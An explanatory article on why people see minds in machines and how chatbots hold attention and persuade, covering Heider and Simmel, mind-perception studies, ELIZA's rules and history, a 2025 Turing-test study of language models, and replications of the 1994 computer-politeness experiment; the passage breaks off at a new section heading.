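# How fluent, responsive and playful machines capture and persuade people

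## Seeing a mind in a machine, and how persuasion is measured

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize cars, pets, storms and gods, and they readily do the same with machines that answer, move, sing or joke. More than a billion people now use chatbots that run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent language. Some users see a mind in the chatbot, spend hours with it, grow fond of it or change an opinion after using it. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects separately, with different measures, but people debating AI in public tend to conflate them.

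### How people come to see an agent

In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though near the end she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, two of them as birds and the rest as people. Nineteen told a connected story, and in a common version two men fight over a girl.

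The same paper describes a second group of viewers, whom Heider and Simmel told to treat the shapes as persons and then asked what kind of person the large triangle was. Of these 36 viewers, 35 (97%) described it as aggressive, a bully or something similar. This shows how closely viewers agreed about the triangle's character once they had been told to treat it as a person, so the 33 out of 34 is better evidence for spontaneous anthropomorphism.

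Viewers interpreted the film mainly from the shapes' movement and timing. They saw a fight because one shape suddenly struck another, and they saw two shapes as allies because they arrived, moved and left together. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to a third group, nearly everyone still described human actions, but the stories varied much more. This evidence is limited because Heider and Simmel composed the film as a little drama, and a viewer who wrote that a triangle was "blinded by rage" did not necessarily believe that cardboard can be angry.

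Chatbots and many robots are responsive. They react promptly to what a person has just done, whereas a film runs the same way whatever the viewer does. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, isolated this feature in an experiment with 83 one-year-olds and a dog-sized lump of brown fake fur. One version of the lump had eyes, a nose and ears, and the other had no face. It sat opposite the infant for a minute. For some infants, hidden experimenters made it beep when the infant babbled and flash its lights when the infant moved. Each of the other infants was matched with one in this responsive group and got the same number of beeps and flashes, at the same rate, but unconnected to anything the infant did. Then the object turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted the looks the other way.

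The average score was 1.35 for the faceless object that had responded and −0.46, no different from chance, for the one that had not. The score for an adult stranger who responded to the infant was 1.62, not statistically different from the 1.54 for a responsive object with a face. Liveliness alone cannot explain the gap between the two faceless objects, because both groups had the same amount of noise and light. Extra attention cannot explain it either, since the infants looked away from the unresponsive object about as often as from the others.

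Infants also followed the turns of an unresponsive object with a face, which scored 1.18, and making it responsive as well brought no reliable gain. The groups were small, with between 13 and 20 infants each. How the infants understood the object is also open to dispute. Johnson and colleagues favour the view that infants took it for a being with intentions, but they accept that the result does not settle the matter. Beier and Carey (2013) interpret the finding more narrowly, as evidence that either cue is enough for an infant to treat a new thing as having a direction of attention. Johnson also showed adults the same object interacting with someone else. In the conditions where infants had followed its turns, adults explained the turning by what the object wanted or was looking at. They described the faceless, unresponsive version as a brown thing that made noise and turned.

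*On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, traces why one person talks to a machine that another treats as an appliance to people's knowledge of human beings and to two motives. When people meet an unfamiliar agent, they first draw on what they already know about human beings, above all themselves, and this knowledge comes to mind more easily if the agent resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework paper on robots, lists voice, gesture, body shape and apparent membership of one's own group among the features that bring this knowledge to mind. The first motive is the wish to understand and predict what the agent will do, which grows when the agent is puzzling and the outcome matters. The second is the need for company.

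On this account, a machine can seem more like someone without looking or sounding more human, either by behaving unpredictably or by being there when nobody else is. Work on chatbots fits the point about unpredictability at least loosely. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports a list of eight chatbot behaviours that lead people to perceive consciousness, and the list includes unexpectedness along with fluency, knowledge, empathy and self-reflection.

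### Able to act, able to feel

People make at least two judgements when they see a mind in something, one about experience and one about agency. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, among them a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about a single quality, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. A statistical analysis sorted 18 mental capacities into two groups, experience (including hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness) and agency (including planning, memory, self-control and communication). People rated God high on agency and low on experience.

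Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and the more experience they saw, the more painful they would have found it to harm the character (0.85). Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for another 8%. People usually see more agency than experience in Kismet and its successors. Rubo and Neumann, in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, summarise decades of work in which people grant artificial agents the capacity to act but typically not to feel.

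People seem to judge language models the same way, at least in the United States. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate language models on 40 capacities, using a seven-point scale. The average was 4.60 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for bodily ones such as feeling tired. A five-minute video that presented the models as companions raised the emotional rating to 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. So a description can shift people's judgement before a conversation starts, although the emotional rating in this study remained low.

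Other surveys seem to contradict this. In one, cited in the 2026 *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 75% then rated it as conscious. Yet when the researchers asked the same people in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

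The wording of the question probably explains much of the disagreement. "Some level of consciousness" includes anyone who answers above zero, and a rating scale introduces a word that people might never have used themselves. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) also questions whether people who call a chatbot conscious believe it or are only endorsing the phrase. It is hard to tell which from a survey.

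### What draws attention and what keeps it

People have to notice a machine before it can have any of these effects on them. Some events draw attention whether or not the person wants them to. In *Motion onset captures attention* (2003), Abrams and Christ had people search for a target letter among distractors. A letter had an advantage if it had just started to move, but not if it was already moving. In *It's alive! animate motion captures visual attention* (2010), Pratt and colleagues found that people respond faster to objects that change course unpredictably, as an animal would, than to objects that move because something has hit them.

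Voices also attract attention. People following one speech stream notice a change in the sound of another, even when they take in little of its content, and they sometimes notice their own name. In *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 39 students in Hong Kong to sort written words while a recording of a busy restaurant played. The students sorted more slowly when a synthetic voice spoke their own name than when it spoke someone else's. The effect is less universal than people often assume. In the older experiments that Li and colleagues review, only 30 to 40% of listeners noticed their name in a message they were ignoring. *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* reports that about half of its young participants did, and cites a study in which just 3% of older adults did.

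This sort of capture does not last. *Dual Processes of Oculomotor Capture by Abrupt Onset* describes it as "involuntary, rapid and short-lived", and people get used to hearing their own name repeatedly. A toy that lights up and calls a child by name can draw a glance this way, but it is unlikely to hold the child's attention for an afternoon.

A more likely reason people stay is that each reply takes up what they have just said and gives them something new to respond to. The remarks about flow, understanding and speed in the ten-country survey are consistent with this, although they show what people noticed, not what made them stay. Slot machines also hold people, through uncertain rewards and without conversation, so tailored replies are not the only thing that can do so.

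### Two routes to persuasion

Holding a person's attention is different from changing their mind. The standard account of how minds change is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. It describes a central route, on which people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, on which they rely on surface signs such as the speaker's expertise, confidence or friendliness, or a long list of reasons. Which route people take depends on whether they have the motive and opportunity to think.

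Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 by telling some students that their university might introduce a compulsory final examination the next year, and others that it might do so in ten years. Those who might have to sit the examination responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to whether the proposal came from a national commission on education or a high-school class. Most real persuasion involves both influences. A chatbot can supply good arguments and a patient, assured manner, so finding that it changed people's opinions doesn't establish which of these was responsible.

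Counterarguing means producing objections, silently or aloud, while someone is trying to persuade you. It is the main defence on the central route, and it takes effort, so distraction weakens it. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock showed in 1976 that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive but strong ones less so, because distracted listeners also miss the merits of a strong argument.

Processing fluency is the felt ease with which a person takes in a statement. People can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed readers simple claims, such as that a certain town is in Chile, in colours that were easy or hard to read. Readers judged the easy-to-read claims true slightly more often. Rhyme and repetition can also make a statement easier to process. A chatbot's clear, smooth sentences will usually be easy to process too, although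 the term doesn't refer to fluency in a language.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

The table lists four effects a humanlike machine can have on a person, and how researchers usually try to detect each.

| Outcome | What it is | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | Seeing the machine as able to think, intend or feel | Ratings of its capacities; the words people choose to describe it |
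| Engagement | Giving it time, messages, return visits or money | Usage logs and payments |
| Attachment | An emotional bond that makes a person seek the system out and feel distress at losing it | Questionnaires about closeness; reactions when the system changes or disappears |
| Persuasion | A change in what a person believes, prefers or does, caused by a message or conversation | Answers or behaviour, compared with those of people who did not get the message |

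Attachment to chatbots resembles the parasocial relationships that Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described in 1956, one-sided bonds in which a viewer feels close to a performer or character who does not know them. But a chatbot answers the user and may store facts about them, so communication goes both ways even if only the user feels affection.

The best evidence that one of these outcomes can change without the others is a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Some talked to a chatbot with a human name and emoji, informal language, varying reply times, warmth and follow-up questions. Others talked to one with a robot emoji and a flat, factual tone. The humanlike version scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and people sent it more messages, but they did not trust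 it more. In a game with real incentives, where each person could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, the two versions received practically the same amount.

Averages hid some differences between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one of the humanlike versions. Each version had about 100 participants per country, so these differences are only leads for further study. The conversations lasted four or five minutes and dealt with subjects like food. A person who confides in a chatbot for months may respond differently.

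Chen and colleagues found that people saw more mental capacities in language models after watching a video that presented the models as companions. However, these viewers trusted the models' answers less than did viewers of a video that presented the models as tools (4.31 against 4.77 out of seven).

Physical reactions are not an easy substitute for questionnaires. A raised heart rate in front of a virtual audience may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as a sense of being watched. Rubo and Neumann add that in some of these experiments researchers secretly listened from behind a one-way mirror, so participants who suspected this could have been nervous about a real audience.

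### Reading the size of an effect

Persuasion studies usually report a percentage-point effect, which is the average shift on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, compared with a control group that did not get the persuasive message. In an invented example, researchers ask 2,000 people how far they agree that their city should ban cars from its centre. They then randomly assign each person to discuss the ban with a chatbot or to discuss something unrelated, and ask again.

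| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who discussed the ban | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| 1,000 people who discussed something else | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The first group moved by 8 percentage points and the control group by 2, so the effect of persuasion is 6 points. The control group may have moved because of a news story that week, or because people answer differently the second time. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, it is reasonable to suppose that the first group would also have moved by 2 points without persuasion.

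A 6-point difference could mean that everyone moved by 6 points or that only one person in ten moved, by 60 points, so it doesn't show that 6% of people changed sides. The figure is also an estimate. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread around the average) of 30 points, comparing the two final averages gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 8.6 points. The figure describes opinions just after the conversation, and the researchers would have to ask both groups again weeks later to learn whether the change lasts.

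Studies that use different scales often report a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation:

*d* = (58 − 52) / 30 = 0.2

By convention, that is a small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group agrees more strongly than about 58% of the control group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. The same 6 points would give a *d* of 0.4 if people's answers were spread half as widely, so a larger *d* doesn't necessarily mean that people's opinions moved further. In the six-country experiment, the humanlike design had a *d* of 0.25 for the number of messages people sent and 0.002 for the points they entrusted to the chatbot.

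## ELIZA, the 1966 program that answered like a therapist

Most historians count ELIZA as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s for a large IBM computer that people could use through a typewriter in another room. Users typed in ordinary English, and the typewriter printed replies in capital letters. ELIZA was a general program that ran conversations from a script, a separate file of keywords and rules. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. *Reading ELIZA* points out that people often confuse the program with this script.

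### From a sentence to a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the method in enough detail to follow by hand. The program looks up each word of the sentence, from left to right, in a list of keywords. The longest list he had tried by then had about 50. As it goes, the program swaps some words wherever they occur, so that "I" and "me" become "you", and "my" becomes "your". It then takes the highest-ranking keyword in the sentence and tries that keyword's patterns until one fits. The pattern splits the sentence into numbered parts, and a template builds the reply by adding stock words to some of those parts.

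One line in Weizenbaum's sample dialogue is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." With the script he printed, the program treats it like this:

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Drops the words before the comma, because none is a keyword | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Finds the keyword "my" and swaps the pronouns | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Tries the pattern "your", followed somewhere by a family word | No match, because "boyfriend" is not on the list of family words |
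| Tries the pattern "anything, *your*, anything" | (1) nothing; (2) your; (3) boyfriend made you come here |
| Fills the first template, "your" plus part 3 | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

The next sentence that fits the same pattern gets the next template, which begins "Why do you say your", so the program doesn't repeat itself too soon. Other templates turn a statement into a question. The program swaps the pronouns in "You don't argue with me" to get "I don't argue with you", then replies "Why do you think I don't argue with you".

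Some of the ranks reflect Weizenbaum's ideas about how people talk. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because he thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, and the program can then ask who that is. In the DOCTOR script, he gave "computer" a rank of 50, while no word on another subject ranks above 15. A user who mentioned computers would therefore get a question such as whether computers worried them.

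If the program finds no keyword, it prints either a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or a sentence from its small memory. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program also stores a reworked copy of the user's sentence. Near the end of the sample dialogue the user types only "Bullies", which matches nothing, and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program printed this stored sentence because it had nothing else to work with, though the reply looks like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the dialogue depends on the user's last sentence alone. Readers who see a developing conversation supply the continuity themselves.

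### Why a therapist

People soon notice when the person they are talking to knows nothing about the world, so Weizenbaum needed a role in which this would seem normal. He chose a therapist who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers and mostly reflects the client's own words back. In his example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

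The therapist role also leaves the user to supply nearly all the material, prompted by the program's questions, and to decide what its replies mean. When the woman in the dialogue types "My father", the program prints "YOUR FATHER", which she could take as sympathy, surprise or a request to go on. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that people saw in the program "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He thought that people protect their sense of being understood by making excuses for odd replies, until they have to make too many and no longer feel understood.

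According to the 1967 paper, new users also had instructions to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never step out of the role. The replies got worse very quickly when someone did.

### What Weizenbaum saw

The 1966 paper contains one sentence about users' beliefs. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many, or what they had been told beforehand.

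The famous story about Weizenbaum's secretary appears in his 1967 paper, not the 1966 one. He says that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he offered the story as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By the time he retold it in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he was alarmed. He wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (reproduced in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

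In a 1972 interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston also quote, Weizenbaum said many psychiatrists were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford, proposed to use conversational programs with real patients. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious and, by Weizenbaum's account, helped him resist the others. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on his 1976 book, he was also shocked by the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

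Later writers named the general tendency the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". Sherry Turkle, writing the same year, described it as the tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Both definitions involve attributing a mind to the program, and the secretary's request doesn't clearly show that she did so. She may have typed something she didn't want her employer to read, and people want the same privacy for a diary. The psychiatrists' enthusiasm is ambiguous too, because a doctor with a long waiting list could want an automated therapist without thinking it understood anyone.

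The anecdotes show that a very simple program could draw at least one person, who knew what it was, into an exchange she wanted to keep private. They can't show how common this was, how long it lasted, or whether a printed list of open questions would have worked as well. They are also poor evidence about the bonds that some people now form with companion chatbots over months, because they describe only a few minutes at a typewriter.

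Some users were probably playing along. They had been instructed to, and Berry and Ciston report that "Please go on" became a running joke at MIT. Someone who types "You are afraid of me" into a computer may be confiding in it, testing it or having fun, and the transcript would look the same in each case.

### Weizenbaum's unrun experiments

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested making ELIZA gradually worse to find the point at which people stop believing in it, and testing what people conclude about the program when they know from the start that it is a machine. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly to study how people interpret machines and never meant it as a chatbot. The 1966 paper's full title, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, fits this view, as does an unpublished outline of such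 experiments in Weizenbaum's archive. In a 1962 article called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", Weizenbaum had already joked that AI programmers should measure their success by the share of observers fooled, multiplied by the time it takes them to catch on.

But Weizenbaum later told McCorduck, more simply, that he had wondered whether simple rules could produce complex-looking replies. He also never ran the experiments. The Massachusetts General group used ELIZA to study two-person conversation. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel examined how people make sense of a program's replies but never published the work. Most controlled tests of whether people treat computers socially came in the 1990s.

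Shrager also disagrees with the word "delusional". He argues that people find meaning in ELIZA's replies by the same process they use in every conversation, and that they usually correct their mistakes easily. This explanation fits the secretary better than Weizenbaum's later diagnosis, since by Weizenbaum's own account she knew she was typing to a machine.

### What the recovered code adds

For about 50 years hardly anyone saw the original program. Bernie Cosell wrote a close copy in another programming language, Lisp, and his version spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobby magazine printed a short version by Shrager that owners of home computers could type in, and hundreds of imitations followed. Many people who remember using ELIZA therefore used a copy.

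In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of an early version of ELIZA among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on a simulated IBM 7094, the type of computer it was originally run on (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). They gave it the published script and the user's half of the 1966 dialogue, changing one "I'm" to "I am" to avoid a fault. It produced the published replies in all but two places, where this version lacked a kind of rule described in the 1966 paper. This is good evidence that the published replies came from the program's rules, without human help.

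The user's half of the dialogue is less reliable. In a March 1965 version that Berry and Ciston found in the archive, the woman hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the printed version. Other lines also vary between versions. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations, and that the "young lady" may never have existed as a single person. Later writers often assume she was the secretary, and one informant told Berry and Ciston the same, but they could not confirm it.

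Lane and colleagues also found a working "teaching" mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. By typing a plus sign, a user could stop the conversation, rewrite the program's rules and carry on. Anyone who used it would have seen exactly how the program produced its replies. The recovered version also crashes on numbers, as in "you are 999 today". Hay's *A Certain Counting Mechanism* corrects Weizenbaum's statement that the program chose among its memory templates at random. In the code, the choice depends on the last word the user typed.

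### ELIZA against people and language models

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge they are human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The judge chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes and then said which was human. The machines replied after a delay that imitated the time a person takes to read, think and type. The results cover 1,023 games.

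A modern version of ELIZA, based on the DOCTOR script, served as a check that judges could spot a weak machine. The other systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o and newer GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

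| System | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's 23% may include guesses, because the judges had to choose someone. If 54% of them recognised the person and the other 46% guessed, about half the guesses would go to ELIZA, which would also give it 23%. Some judges did choose ELIZA deliberately, often because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Another was 87% sure that ELIZA was the human, apparently because the real person had been so hostile.

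GPT-4o writes far better English than ELIZA, yet judges picked the two as human about equally often. Without a persona, even GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, but judges picked it twice as often when it had one. Fluent, relevant answers were evidently not enough to pass as a person in 2025, when many judges knew roughly how chatbots write. When judges explained their choices, they mentioned style most often (27% of games), then how the conversation went (23%). Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

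Judges were also right more often when they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something. The persona was partly meant to hide how much the model knew, and its instructions included having no "expansive world knowledge". Weizenbaum, by contrast, used the therapist's role to hide how little his program knew. That role was little help in a test where most judges made small talk, and one judge cited a witness's habit of always asking questions back as a reason for the verdict.

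Jones and Bergen doubt that short messages and slang explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Their doubt is reasonable, but they did not test ELIZA with the same slang, so the experiment can't show how much the models' ability contributed beyond this style. It probably contributed a good deal, because a language model can keep up the persona whatever the judge types, whereas ELIZA can only apply its rules or print a stock phrase.

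The test also didn't measure what worried Weizenbaum. The judges were trying to spot a machine and could compare it with a person, while his secretary was alone with what she knew was a program. Judging a witness to be human is also different from feeling understood by it, which Weizenbaum's users may have felt even though they knew ELIZA wasn't human.

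## Politeness to computers, from a 1994 experiment to today's chatbots

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began testing whether people follow social rules with computers that they know to be machines. He took experiments from social psychology and replaced one of the people with a computer. The best-known example, which he published with Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber in 1994, concerns politeness. When a teacher asks students how the lesson went, they usually answer more kindly than they would if somebody else asked.

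### The computer that asked about itself

Thirty Stanford students took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar (2023) later repeated the procedure and describes it in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Each student sat at a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student rated how much they already knew about it. The instructions said that the computer would use these ratings to choose further facts from a store of 1,000. Everyone actually saw the same 20 facts in the same order, and this false explanation was meant to make the computer seem responsive.

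Each student then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The questions had no correct answers, but the computer told every student that they had got eight right. It also praised its own teaching as it went through the answers, so the polite response was to praise it too. Each student then gave 21 ratings of how well adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm" described the session. One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the third on paper.

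The students who answered on the same computer gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who had moved to the other one. The first group's answers also varied less. Nass and his colleagues took this as a second sign of politeness, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than white lies do. *Are people polite to computers?*, a fuller 1999 report by Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, adds that ratings given on paper were also less positive, and that a second study, of 30 people, had the same result with computers that spoke.

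### An automatic response

Nass and his colleagues built a general theory on results like these and called it "computers are social actors". In 1996, Nass and others wrote that the social rules that guide how people treat each other also apply to how they treat computers. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), people who knew computers well rated a computer's praise as more valid when it was for another computer than when it was for itself. They also treated different voices as different individuals. In a 1997 experiment, people thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects.

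The students in the politeness experiment used computers every day, and many could program. The researchers had also removed most human touches from the computer. It had no face or voice, referred to itself as "this computer" and never mentioned feelings. But it used language, seemed to respond to the student and did a teacher's job.

In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Nass argued that people respond this way automatically, without believing that the machine is human. For nearly all of human history, only living things behaved socially, so people evolved to react quickly to social signals, and a few decades with computers was too little time to change that. They distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain. They also thought age and experience made no difference: "*All* people automatically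 and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

The theory is still influential. Stanford University lecture slides conclude from the experiment that a product should not itself ask people what they think of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks, starts its discussion of polite machines from the theory. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as "automatic and unconscious", even in technical experts.

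But a kinder rating doesn't show that the kindness was automatic. The students who moved to another machine, or to paper, may have inferred from the move that the researchers wanted a detached opinion. The effect also differs from the courtesy of someone who types "please" to a chatbot, who does so knowingly and perhaps just out of habit.

### The same experiment in 2022

For almost 30 years, nobody closely repeated the experiment with a desktop computer. Heyselaar did in 2022, with 132 people, average age 23, from the participant pool of Radboud University in the Netherlands. She kept the original scripts, facts and questions, and the computer's impersonal language. She left out the paper questionnaire because people might answer differently on paper than on screen for reasons unrelated to politeness.

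| | 1994 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated on the same computer | 10 | 74 |
| People who rated on a different computer | 10 | 58 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The replication found neither the difference in ratings nor the difference in spread. The original gap in ratings was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In the replication it was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3. The new data therefore rule out anything like the original effect in this group of people, but a small politeness effect could still exist.

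Heyselaar mentions that her participants might have been polite after all. Many people now assume that all their devices are connected, so those who moved to the second computer may have thought the first one would have access to their ratings. If so, they would have been polite in both rooms, which fits the equal averages. The paper questionnaire could have helped test this explanation, since few people would expect a computer to have access to answers written on paper.

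### Why the effect may have disappeared

Heyselaar's own explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. People tend to rate new technology generously and then get used to it. She points to studies in which people responded socially to a talking car system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, when both were unusual. If she is right, chatbots may also stop seeming like social actors within a generation.

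Her sorting of the earlier studies is less convincing. She counts Amazon's Alexa, in a 2020 paper, as new technology and robots in 2021 as familiar, although far more people had a voice assistant at home than a robot. Her list of successful replications also includes a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones, which most of its participants had probably used for years. In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles, only experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from a person.

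The original effect may also have been much smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. A study this small can detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it. The 1999 report makes a pure fluke less likely, but its two studies were no larger. Heyselaar's experiment can't show whether the effect faded or was always small, because nobody ran a large version in 1994.

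Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argued in 2020 that people who have spent years with talking devices develop separate scripts for dealing with them and no longer borrow the ones they use with people. Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language* describes this view alongside a study in which speakers lengthened their words and raised their pitch when they had to correct an error, much as they might to be heard over background noise. Etzrodt and Engesser ask people to place voice assistants on a scale between thing and person, rather than choose one or the other.

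This view keeps part of the original theory, because a script learned from machines can still run automatically. People could therefore respond to a computer without thinking and still not be polite to it. On Heyselaar's novelty account, each new kind of machine should bring the old social responses back for a while, whereas if people have learned habits, they should carry some of them over to a new machine from the start.

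Lombard and Xu (2021) had already revised the theory in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* before Heyselaar's results came out. They say that strong social cues (a face, a gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape) should be enough to produce a social response. Weaker cues, including written language, size and simple movement, may not be, so a desktop computer that only prints text might not produce one. However, they also say that responsiveness should be enough on its own, and the tutoring program was designed to seem responsive, so Heyselaar's result is hard to reconcile with the revised theory too.

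### Smaller effects and selective ones

Other replications are mixed. In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch adapted the politeness test of Nass and colleagues for a robot, and their data did not support the hypothesis. Replication has been somewhat more successful with chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) revisited a 2019 experiment on customer-service chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which in turn improved their opinion of the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

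Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies to compare people's social responses to a machine with their responses to a person who performed equally well. The table gives some of the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*. A negative number means that people did or saw less of something with a machine.

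| Response to the partner | Difference, machine minus human |
|---|---|
| Seeing it as able to act intentionally | −0.71 |
| Helping, sharing and considering its perspective | −0.65 |
| Seeing it as competent | −0.46 |
| Moral behaviour and guilt | −0.38 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 |
| Telling it personal things | +0.03 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. People were about as willing to rely on and confide in a machine as a person, but they were much less generous to it. The difference in generosity contradicts the strong version of the theory, in which people treat computers just as they treat each other. A weaker version could still be true, because the comparison doesn't show whether people give machines some consideration or none.

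People can also see something as more humanlike without being more considerate towards it. Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *One size fits all?* that people who spent three days with a small robot at home came to see it as more humanlike, but were no more likely to leave the robot a choice when picking objects.

### Changing how human a chatbot seems

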